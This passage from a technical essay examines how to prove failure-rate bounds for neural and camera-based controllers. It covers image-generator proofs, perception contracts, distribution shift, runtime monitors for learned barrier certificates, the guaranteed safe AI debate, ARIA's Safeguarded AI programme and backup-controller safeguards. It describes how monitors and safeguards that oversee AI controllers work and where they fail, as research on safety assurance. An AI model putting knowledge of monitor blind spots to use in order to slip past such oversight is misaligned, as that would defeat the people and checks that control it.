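| SySCoRe, building | 7, reduced to 2 | 6 | 0.973 | 27,000 |
| *Training with Hard Constraints*, largest system proved in full | 5 | Unlimited | 0.95 | 50,000 |
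| LUCID, car with neural controller | 3 | 5 | 0.5366 | 463,000 |
| IntervalMDP.jl, building | 7 | 6 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 million |

The last column does not measure how tight the bounds are, because the 0.95 was a preset threshold and some of these systems may in fact fail often. Random disturbances could push a room's temperature outside a one-degree range on a few per cent of runs, however good the proof is.

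Even so, every bound is at least 300 times the landing target, and none of the systems combines the drone's 12 variables, 600 decisions and neural controller. LUCID's car is the only system in the table controlled by a neural network, and its bound is among the weakest.

The competition report contains one figure below the landing target, but it is an estimate from simulated runs, not a proved bound. It is the probability that two self-driving cars collide when they change into the same lane at once. Each car has five continuous state variables, and the second car may notice the first and turn back. A version of multilevel splitting put the probability as low as 5.4 in ten million, while plain simulation recorded no collisions.

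## What changes when the controller depends on a camera?

The closed-loop proofs in the last two sections concern controllers that receive a few measurements, such as height, speed and tilt. Suppose the delivery drone instead finds its landing pad with a camera that produces greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, so the network has 307,200 inputs. When the network had 12 inputs, halving the range of each one gave a verifier 4,096 pieces to check. With 307,200 inputs, the number of pieces has more than 92,000 digits.

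When the controller depends on a camera, a safety proof must cover every image the camera could record from each position, so a faster verifier alone would not be enough. Equations of motion connect a rotor command to the drone's next position, but no formula connects that position to the image, which also depends on the light, the weather, dirt on the lens and objects on the lawn. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter.

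The requirement is just as hard to write down. "Tilt stays below 15 degrees" is an inequality, but "detects every pedestrian" needs a formula that separates the grids of brightness values that show a pedestrian from all the others. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary. Verifiers usually avoid this problem by taking one real image and proving that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's output. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that this covers noise but not a change of lighting or skid marks on a runway.

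### An image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the camera, using a generative adversarial network. In this method, a generator makes images while another network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator receives the machine's state and a few "latent" numbers, which stand for everything else that affects the image. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that turns a state and some latent numbers into a command, and a verifier can treat it like any other small network.

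The test case was a light aircraft taxiing down a runway at five metres per second. Its controller received images of only 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing. The generator took four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two latent numbers. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and calculated the reachable sets. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below ten degrees, it also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

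Both results assume that the real camera records only images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. This measure helps compare generators, but it does not show that any of them covers every real image. They also cut the range of the latent numbers by a fifth, because values near the edges often produced unrealistic images. The proof gives no failure probability because nobody knows how often a real image falls outside the set the generator can produce.

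Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues consider vehicles in a given synthetic 3D scene, where a program can calculate the image from any position, so no learned generator is needed. But the proof applies only to places that look like the scene.

### The semi-probabilistic guarantee

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, add a probability to this approach. They assume known equations of motion and a generator that comes close to every possible image: for any state and any visual conditions, some choice of latent numbers gives an image within a distance ε of the real one. The method then has three steps:

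1. Draw N starting states at random from the distribution the machine will meet in use.
2. For each start, calculate the reachable set over K control steps. At every step, allow all latent numbers and all images within ε of a generated one.
3. Count the starts whose reachable set stays safe, and call this number V.

With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new start is safe for K steps is at least

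V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it treats the starting state as random and the visual conditions as the worst possible. Ma and colleagues chose this split because engineers can often sample starting states, while the distribution of visual conditions is much harder to describe or sample.

They tested it on four systems.

| System | Image size in pixels | Images used to train the generator | Safety requirement |
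|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft, simulated | 8 × 16 | 20,000 | Within 12.5 m of the centre line |
| Car following a lane, simulated | 8 × 16 | 20,000 | Within 1 m of the lane's centre |
| One-tenth-scale car in a model city | 8 × 16 | 400, added to the simulated car's | Within 1 m of the lane's centre |
| Drone facing an obstacle, simulated | 64 × 64 | 20,000 | Height 0.2–15 m, roll and pitch up to 69° |

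Each controller began as a network that already worked well in ordinary runs. Further training then penalised wide bounds on the reachable set, concentrated on the starting states that were hardest to verify, and gradually lengthened the horizon. Ma and colleagues plot the guaranteed probability of safety against the horizon and report that it is significantly higher with their training than with three earlier methods for training safe controllers. One of those methods failed completely on the drone because it has to verify the controller over all possible inputs.

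The published formula limits how high any of these probabilities can be. With 2,000 starts and 95% confidence, it subtracts 3.0 percentage points, so the guaranteed probability cannot exceed 97.0% even if every start passes. The resulting 3.0% bound on failure is 30,000 times the landing target of one in a million. Much of this looseness is avoidable. If all 2,000 starts pass, the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 0.15%, which is 20 times lower. Reaching the target would take about 1.8 trillion starts with the published formula, compared with about 3 million with the zero-failure formula.

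The assumption about the generator is a more serious weakness. It has to hold for every state and visual condition, but Ma and colleagues checked it by measuring the average squared error on a test set, which can be tiny even when an important detail is wrong. If a power line covers eight pixels of a 64 × 64 image and the generator can't draw it, the error averaged over the image is at most 0.2% of the maximum. The simulated car's training images stop 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane, so the generator has to extrapolate in the last 20 centimetres before the limit. The drone's task is to avoid an obstacle, but the safety properties listed for it restrict only its height and tilt.

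### A statistical model of perception errors

A second approach leaves images out of the proof and models how often perception goes wrong. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied it to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and counted how often the detector found the obstacle in each. They replaced each detection rate with a confidence interval, then widened the interval to allow for changes in the rate within the bin. A model checker, a program that calculates probabilities in probabilistic models, combined these intervals with the car's motion to find the lowest and highest possible probability of stopping in time.

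One experiment used the detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, collecting 181,000 images from 500 runs at six metres per second. The car then braked by itself 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and crashed 330 times. The calculated range contained the observed safety rate for every bin width tested, while the range from an earlier method that used the raw detection rates never contained it.

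This is a good test of whether the ranges are valid, but it reveals little about tightness at low failure rates, because the car crashed in two thirds of the runs. The proof assumes that the widening, which Cleaveland and colleagues take from a fitted curve, is large enough, and that the chance of detection depends only on the car's current state. The confidence intervals also treat images as independent. A five-metre bin holds roughly nine images from each run, or 4,300 in all. If those nine were near-copies, the bin would hold only about 500 independent observations and its interval should be about three times as wide.

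*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) extends such models from yes-or-no detections to errors in an estimated position. It then uses data from a new environment to calculate how likely the model is to still fit in each region of states. For an overall figure, it recommends the median across regions, because regions with little data would otherwise dominate. The median is a weak basis for a safety claim, since the model may fit much worse in nearly half of the regions and the drone may have to fly through them.

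### A contract on the error

The third approach is a perception contract, a stated limit on perception error, chosen so that the rest of the loop is provably safe whenever the error stays within that limit. Suppose the drone's camera network estimates the sideways offset from the pad's centre, and each command moves the drone back by half the estimated offset. If the estimate is never wrong by more than e, the new offset is at most half the old one plus half of e. With e = 0.5 metres, a drone that starts within half a metre of the centre stays within half a metre. This proof holds for any number of decisions and any camera network that meets the error limit.

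The proof still requires evidence that perception satisfies the contract. As with the wind limit in a deterministic proof, the bound on failure can be no lower than the share of landings that break the contract. Testing the contract takes as many landings as testing the drone itself, and someone has to measure the true position throughout each one. The test is also harder to pass, because a single bad estimate breaks the contract, even though it often does no harm. A larger e would make violations rarer, but in this example the proof fails for any e above half a metre.

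A contract that holds for most images is of limited use. If the estimate is within e of the true value in 99.9% of images, adding up the risk over the 600 decisions in a landing shows only that the contract is violated on at most 60% of landings. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* notes that in earlier work, a probabilistic guarantee about the model of perception did not translate into a probability that the whole system is safe.

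### When errors come together

As with Pai's runway signs, the effect of a per-image error rate depends on how the errors cluster in time. Suppose the drone can tolerate nine missed images in a row but not ten, and the detector misses the pad in 1% of images. If misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten images in a given run is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the detector always misses either all ten or none, the chance is 10⁻², which is 10¹⁸ times higher for the same per-image error rate.

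A simple model covers the cases between independent misses and fully correlated ones. Let r be the chance that a miss follows a miss, with the overall miss rate fixed at 1%. The chance of missing ten particular images in a row is then 0.01 × r⁹. A landing has 600 images, so a run of ten misses could start at many points.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Ten given images all missed | Ten misses in a row during a landing |
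|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 18% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

If misses are completely dependent across images, they are all confined to 1% of landings. At 90% dependence, they come in bursts that average ten images and affect many more landings, so complete dependence is not the worst case for a landing.

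Perception errors are likely to cluster in time, because successive video frames look much alike and the sunlight that blinded OpenPilot's camera lasts longer than a tenth of a second. But the perception studies above don't measure clustering directly. Cleaveland and colleagues recorded about 360 images per run, enough to count how often one miss follows another, but they report only the detection rate at each distance. Raw detection rates failed to predict the car's crashes, which may be a sign of clustering. The failure could also come from the coarse bins, or from collecting the images at six metres per second and testing at 20.

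An engineer can add memory to a statistical model by giving it separate miss rates after a miss and after a detection. Estimating them takes a lot of data because misses are rare. A set of 4,300 images with a 1% miss rate contains about 43 misses. If eight of them are followed by another miss, the estimate of r, the miss rate after a miss, is 19%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 33%. If r were 33%, the drone would miss ten images in a row on nearly 200 landings per million.

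Generator-based proofs and contracts avoid this problem by allowing for the worst permitted error at every step, so they cover any pattern of errors over time. Their bounds are looser because they also account for long sequences of worst-case errors that may never occur.

### Predicting safety from recent images

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) train networks to estimate the probability that a machine will be safe a certain number of steps later. The networks use the last few images and commands, and need no equations of motion or model of the camera. Some of them first predict what the camera will see, then classify the predicted scene as safe or unsafe.

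They compared eight designs on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and small physical cars that steer by camera. The most dangerous mistake is labeling an unsafe future as safe. For the racing car, the lowest rate of this mistake for any design was 17% of unsafe cases at 60 steps ahead and 34% at 180. For the physical cars, it was 25% at 30 steps and 37% at 90.

Mao and colleagues think probabilities suit such uncertain systems better than yes-or-no labels. They sort the predictions into groups and use conformal prediction to bound the difference between the average predicted probability and the observed safety rate in each group. The bounds were meant to hold 95% of the time, and they held 96–99% of the time on test data. The average bound was 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the pole and 6 for the physical cars.

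A car could use such a prediction to decide when to slow down. The prediction cannot show that a system meets the landing target, because even a prediction of certain safety would allow a failure rate of about 4%, which is 40,000 times the target. The guarantee also applies to the average over a group of predictions drawn from the same data, so an individual prediction can be much further off.

### Models with no separate perception output

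End-to-end models turn camera images directly into commands. They include recent driving systems and vision-language-action models, which control a robot from images and a written instruction. A contract needs an estimate with measurable error, and these models may not produce one. Developers can train a model to also output the pad's position, but an accurate output does not prove that the model uses that position to choose commands.

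Statistical models have a similar problem because there are no detections to count. An engineer could instead record the commands and model how they vary with the machine's state. But a controller that retains information from earlier images can give different commands in the same state, so the statistical model would also have to include that information.

The image generator still works in principle, since it only requires a network that turns images into commands. The end-to-end controllers that Ma and colleagues verified are small and use low-resolution grey images. Vision-language-action models often have billions of weights, and a generator for them would have to produce detailed colour images, sometimes from several cameras at once.

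The remaining methods treat the whole system as a black box. *Quantiva: Quantitative Verification of Autonomous Driving* fits a simpler model to the behaviour of Interfuser, a learned driving system, in a given traffic scenario. It then proves safety properties of the simpler model that also hold for Interfuser with a stated probability. The method divides the possible settings of a scenario into safe regions, with different levels of guarantee, and unsafe regions with confirmed failures. It certified five scenarios as safe, but all were simulated, so an engineer would still have to find out how often real traffic resembles them.

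## Does a bound survive conditions that differ from its model or data?

A barrier certificate for the drone applies only to the equations and the wind distribution used in its proof. A count of clean landings supports a bound only if later landings come from the same distribution as the counted ones, and conformal prediction depends on the same assumption about its data.

Doubt about whether a bound's conditions hold can matter much more than the size of the bound. Suppose an engineer proves that a drone's failure rate is one in a million landings under a wind model, and is 99% sure the model is right. If the model is wrong, the drone might fail once in a thousand landings. The overall chance of failure on the next landing is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the 1% doubt. Improving the proved bound to one in a billion would only reduce the total to about 10 in a million.

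### Two corrections for a change of conditions

Let P(x) be the probability of conditions x in the tests or the model, and Q(x) their probability in use. The sum of P(x) over all the conditions in which the drone fails is p, the failure probability in the tests, and the sum of Q(x) over the same conditions is the failure probability in use.

The first correction uses the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. "The drone fails" is one such event, so the failure probability in use is at most

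p + d.

The second correction uses a ratio. If no conditions are more than r times likelier in use than in the tests, each term in the sum grows by a factor of at most r, and the failure probability in use is at most

rp.

Both corrections assume that the drone itself stays the same, so neither covers a software update.

The drone fails once in ten million calm landings and once in ten thousand gusty ones. In the tests, 1% of landings are gusty, so the drone fails 1.1 times per million landings. The table shows how the overall failure rate changes when only the share of gusty landings changes.

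| Gusty landings in use | True failures per million | Bound from p + d | Bound from rp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 1.2 | 1,001 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 2.1 | 10,001 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 20 | 190,001 | 22 |

The first correction is so loose because it allows for the drone failing on all of the extra gusty landings. Even if p were zero, d would have to be at most one in a million for the drone to meet its target. Ordinary data cannot show that d is this small. Measuring the 1% share of gusty landings to within one in a million would take about 38 billion landings, and wind is only one of the conditions that might change. Ruling out a new hazard that appears on one landing in a million would take 3 million landings in the new conditions, and the engineer could use those to test the drone directly.

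The ratio correction is much tighter here, but r has to hold for every possible condition. If it never snowed during the tests and it snows in use, r is infinite.

In the crude gust model, both corrections can fail after a small change. The drone fails when the strongest gust is more than 9.5 metres per second above average. If the standard deviation of that gust's speed is 2.2 metres per second instead of 2, the failure rate rises from one per million to nearly eight. The total variation distance between the two bell curves is 4.6%, so the first correction gives a bound of 46,000 failures per million. The second gives no bound, because the ratio between the curves grows without limit as gusts become more extreme.

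Combining the corrections works better. The ratio is at most 10 except for extreme gusts, which occur on 1.8 landings per million. Counting those landings as failures gives a bound of about 12 per million, which is close to the true rate. But this calculation requires knowing the shape of both curves out to gusts that rare.

### Bounds for the worst plausible distribution

A distributionally robust method proves a bound for every distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. The two corrections above are simple examples. A larger set is more likely to include the real distribution but gives a looser bound.

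Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, considers all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which engineers can estimate from a moderate amount of data. The method measures risk by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. For a network, the loss could be how far an output goes beyond its safe limit, with negative values for safe outputs. If the CVaR is at most zero, the output exceeds its limit in at most a fraction ε of cases. Unlike a failure probability, CVaR also accounts for how far the output exceeds the limit. Kishida's method encloses the network's activation functions in quadratic inequalities and uses convex optimisation to check that the worst CVaR over all these distributions is acceptable.

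At small risk levels, this protection requires the method to cover a very large region. With n uncertain inputs and a risk level of ε, the region's radius is √(n/ε) standard deviations. For two inputs and a risk of one in a million, that is about 1,400 standard deviations, compared with 5.3 if the inputs follow a bell curve. For the drone's strongest gust, a single input with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, the region would extend to 2,000 metres per second, almost six times the speed of sound. The region is this large because the same mean and variance also fit a distribution in which the gust is nearly always average but extremely strong about once in a million landings.

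The same problem appears if the engineer keeps the drone's real limit of 9.5 metres per second. The best possible bound on the probability of a stronger gust, given only the mean and variance, is 4/(4 + 9.5²), or 4.2%, which is about 42,000 times the figure from the bell curve.

Kishida's experiments use much larger risk levels. In a control example with two state variables and three hidden neurons, ε ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. In another experiment, a network classified handwritten digits using inputs drawn from six distributions, all with the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6. The network made no errors on uniform or normal inputs but misclassified 5.7% of inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution. This supports the case for robust methods, since distributions with the same mean and covariance can lead to very different failure rates.

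An engineer could get a much tighter bound by also assuming that the gust follows a bell curve, but the bound would then depend on the curve being right in its far tail.

### The gap between simulator and machine

For simulated tests, the important difference is between the simulator and the real drone. He and colleagues add separate error terms for the drone and its surroundings, but someone has to measure those errors.

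One way to bound a real drone's failure rate using simulation is to record the wind and starting position of each real landing, simulate a landing under the same conditions, and compare the two paths. The engineer chooses a margin in advance and checks how often the paths differ by more than that. If a real landing fails while the paths stay within the margin, the simulated drone must have come within the margin of an unsafe state. The real failure rate is therefore at most the probability that the simulated drone comes within the margin of an unsafe state plus the probability that the paths differ by more than the margin.

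Suppose the engineer makes 3,000 real landings, and every pair of paths stays within the margin. Then, with 95% confidence, at most one landing in a thousand exceeds it. Suppose also that the margin has the same effect as lowering the drone's gust limit from 9.5 to 9 metres per second, which raises the simulated failure rate from 1 to 3.4 per million. The total bound is about 1,003 per million, and almost all of it comes from the small number of real landings. More simulation cannot reduce that part, and reducing it to one in a million would take 3 million real landings, as many as testing without a simulator would need.

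A simulator can still be good enough for training. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The developers used three extra springs to approximate the hardest part to model, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. That was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but the approximation has no certified error bound. Winning games doesn't show how often the simulated ball goes somewhere the real one would not.

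### Checking the assumptions during use

If an engineer cannot establish beforehand that a model is accurate, a monitor can check for signs of model error during use. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that tests the condition that a certificate's danger score does not rise on average from one step to the next.

The method works like betting against the certificate:

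1. Start each run with one unit of imaginary money.
2. Before each step, choose a stake λ using only what has happened so far. It can be zero, and it can be at most 1 divided by the current danger score, so that the money never becomes negative.
3. After the step, multiply the money by 1 + λ × (new score − old score).
4. Raise an alarm if the money reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted risk of a false alarm.

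If the certificate is valid, the score doesn't rise on average, so these bets are fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the money grows twentyfold. The guarantee doesn't require a model of the machine, and it is "anytime-valid", which means it holds even though the monitor checks after every step and can stop at any moment.

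The guarantee covers a single run. At α = 5%, a fleet making 1,000 landings a day could average up to 50 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a day requires α = 0.1%, so the money has to grow a thousandfold before the alarm sounds.

No corresponding guarantee limits how long the monitor takes to detect an invalid certificate. If the drone's danger score rises by 1% at every decision, the money grows by only 1% per decision, even with the largest permitted stake. It would take 302 decisions to reach 20, just over half of the 600 in the landing. Reaching 1,000 would take 695 decisions, more than the landing has.

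Cao and colleagues found similar delays. In one test, they trained a neural controller and certificate for a two-variable oscillator on samples. The certificate was invalid from the start, but the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the alarm level. Without the monitor, 42.9% of runs became unsafe within 400 steps. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%. On another system, an added disturbance made a valid certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs. These alarms were statistically correct because the certificate was invalid, but no run became unsafe, so stopping them would have prevented no accidents.

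Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. They tried an alarm threshold that started low and rose during the run, one that stayed constant, and one that started high and fell.

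| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alarms | Unsafe runs out of 180 with faults |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| Low at first | 27% | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| High at first | 10% | 65 |

The best result therefore has the weakest guarantee against false alarms, although none occurred in the 30 runs without faults. Some faults also moved the arm too fast for the monitor. In the worst cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (about two seconds), before enough evidence had built up.

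Stopping made the arm safer, but the arm completed only 10 of the 180 tasks at the setting with 19 unsafe runs. Cao and colleagues then used a few extra runs with each fault to estimate how the arm was responding to commands, and adjusted the commands to compensate. With this change, the arm completed 101 tasks and left the workspace once. The monitor helped collect data for correcting the controller, but these results don't provide a failure bound for the corrected controller.

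The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the drone's certificate is valid, because a hazard that appears on one landing in 100,000 can't be detected in the others. A drone in mid-air can't stop by locking its joints, so an alarm helps only if something else can land it safely.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

The accuracy of models is also the main issue in a wider debate about AI safety. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For the drone, the model could be the equations of flight with a wind distribution, the specification could be a limit of one failure per million landings, and the proof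 could be a checked barrier certificate.

The proposal covers much more than controllers for single machines. Its supporters hope to use it for AI systems too capable for today's testing methods, in areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. They also expect AI to help write the models and proofs.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had no internal faults of certain kinds, but not that the rover would land safely. An analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Dickson also calls the world models in self-driving cars little more than rough approximations, and expects guarantees to cover at most rough approximations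 of physical behaviour over short periods.

The objection is even stronger for biology. Supporters had suggested proving that DNA synthesis machines cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

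Dickson also criticises supporters for promising a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé replies that the proposal doesn't require a zero failure rate, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This answers that criticism but leaves the complaint about accuracy, since a probability calculated from a wrong model can also be wrong.

Ammann answers the accuracy objection by arguing that a model can be imprecise and still correct. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. A proof that covers every behaviour such a model allows also covers the real system, as long as the system stays within those behaviours. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body. The check would reject some useful gene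 therapies, but that is acceptable for a cautious test. Ammann adds that a monitor can switch to a more cautious controller if observations stop fitting the model, and that the approach suits areas with well-understood science and little chaotic behaviour.

In a comment on Ammann's article, a critic who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models could be both correct and useful. The critic also said that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

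The second point is too strong. A guarantee that depends on a model is still useful, and a monitor can sometimes detect that the model no longer applies. The first point is harder to answer for the drone. A model that allows any wind up to eight metres per second supports a bound of one in a million only if stronger winds are at least that rare. Raising the limit makes the model more likely to be correct, but if it is raised far enough, no controller can land safely in every wind the model allows. Ammann is right that a model doesn't have to be exact, but somebody still has to show that real conditions stay within it often enough. For very low failure rates, that takes either an enormous amount of data or a physical reason why the limit cannot be exceeded.

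### ARIA's change of direction

The largest practical test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA (2024) spoke of giving AI systems the same kind of safety assurances as nuclear power and passenger aviation when it announced the programme's plans. The programme was going to build tools for modelling and proof, develop AI that could use them, and demonstrate the results on physical systems.

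It has since dropped or reduced much of this plan. ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says the £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead. Ammann also thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

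According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications. First-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. The main application is now cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Cybersecurity largely avoids the dispute about world models because a program is already a formal object, but proofs about it still rely on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker.

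The programme runs until the end of 2027, and controlling physical systems is still one of its longer-term aims. Its tools are meant to support neural certificates, which AI systems would search for and a small, trusted program would check. This could make it much easier to find a barrier certificate for the drone. The engineer would still need evidence from real landings that the certificate's model of the wind and the drone is accurate enough for a one-in-a-million target.

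## Can a safeguard or a combination of parts supply the number?

An engineer who cannot prove the drone's network safe can add a much simpler component that overrides dangerous commands, and prove only that component safe. Fighter jets already carry such components, although these safeguards usually override a human pilot.

### Switching to a backup controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic design. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes each command. A monitor checks the command, and a simple backup controller takes over if the monitor rejects it. In the classic version, the Simplex architecture, the backup replaces the primary controller completely.

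The monitor has to act well before the drone reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the drone is descending at 3 metres per second, and the backup can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The drone needs 0.9 metres to stop and falls another 0.3 metres in the tenth of a second before the next decision, so the backup must take over at a height of at least 1.2 metres. At half a metre the drone is still in the air, but the backup can no longer prevent a hard impact.

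For each command, the monitor could work as follows:

1. Predict the drone's state a tenth of a second later if it carries out the network's command.
2. From that state, simulate the backup controller, which levels the drone and brings it to a hover.
3. Accept the command if the simulated drone avoids every unsafe state and ends in a hover that the backup can maintain.
4. Otherwise, hand control to the backup. It can still reach a hover, because the previous check established that it could.

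If the predictions are right, the drone always has an escape route, whatever the network does. The proof doesn't involve the network, so it remains valid after retraining, unlike a record of clean test landings. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs out, so a real backup would also need a slow, cautious way of landing.

Designs differ in what happens after a switch to the backup. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the backup traditionally stays in control for good. Its own design returns control to the network and retrains it to behave more safely. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) adds checks during operation, so the backup doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions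 within the group, even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A complete switch can abandon a landing that needed only a small correction. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, looks for the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. At each decision it does the following:

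1. Search for a sequence of N commands that begins as close as possible to the network's command, keeps the predicted drone within its limits, and ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep it safe.
2. If there is such a sequence, carry out its first command. When the network's own command can begin a safe sequence, it passes unchanged.
3. If there is none, follow what remains of the last successful plan, adjusting it over the shorter time left.
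4. If that plan runs out, the drone has reached the final safe set, and the known controller takes over.

The filter learns its model of the machine from data. To allow for errors in that model, it tightens the limits on its plans and avoids states where it has too little data to predict well. The engineer chooses the required probability that the machine stays safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter only in simulation, but in one test, close to the landing example, a quadrotor with 12 state variables learned to approach a landing position quickly.

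### What the safeguard has to know

Both designs need a model of the machine, limits on its commands and disturbances, its current state, and a set of states in which a known controller can keep it safe. Small errors in any of these can matter. If a weak battery lets the backup slow the drone by only 4 metres per second every second, a drone that switches at 1.2 metres hits the ground at 1.3 metres per second. If instead the battery is sound but the height reading is 30 centimetres too high, the drone hits at 1.7 metres per second.

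An engineer can allow for a range of battery strengths and sensor errors, but the monitor then has to intervene earlier and more often. If the monitor looks further ahead, the backup has more time to recover, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can also make the prediction more sensitive to noise.

Sensor errors also affect how a safeguard should intervene. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two safeguards for small drones that use learned controllers to stay apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Both safeguards used the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. One restricted the controller's commands and did not measurably improve safety. The other gave the controller the worst-case positions and left its commands unrestricted, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. The controller had learned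 to resolve conflicts over several steps, and restricting one step at a time disrupted those manoeuvres.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants a proof. The better safeguard worked because the unproved network responded well to the altered positions, so its benefit depends on the component it was supposed to make irrelevant.

### Safeguards in flight

The best-known safeguard in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter jets. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

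The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It says the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which leaves one in 50. If the drone's network failed on one landing in 1,000 and its safeguard were equally effective, 20 landings per million would fail. Auto GCAS also has an easier task in one respect, because the ground doesn't move. According to the page, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database.

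The page counts rescues but not flight hours or unnecessary interventions, so it does not show how often the system takes over. A more recent experiment has the same gap. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safeguard called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

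The weight λ is nearly zero when the aircraft is far from its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can still recover. For limits on position, the backup was a level 180-degree turn.

In September 2024, Guardrails passed all 14 tests over five flights, including some in which a pilot tried to break the limits. The test aircraft, VISTA, can fly under AI control, but a human flew it in these tests. Even if the tests had been a random sample of normal flying, 14 successes would give a 95% upper bound of 19% on the failure rate.

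One of the tests also shows that a guarantee proved for a simplified model can fail in flight. Guardrails had to keep the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 times the force of gravity. In the model, the actual load never overshoots the commanded load, so limiting the command is enough to guarantee this. The real aircraft overshot by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to a delay in its response.

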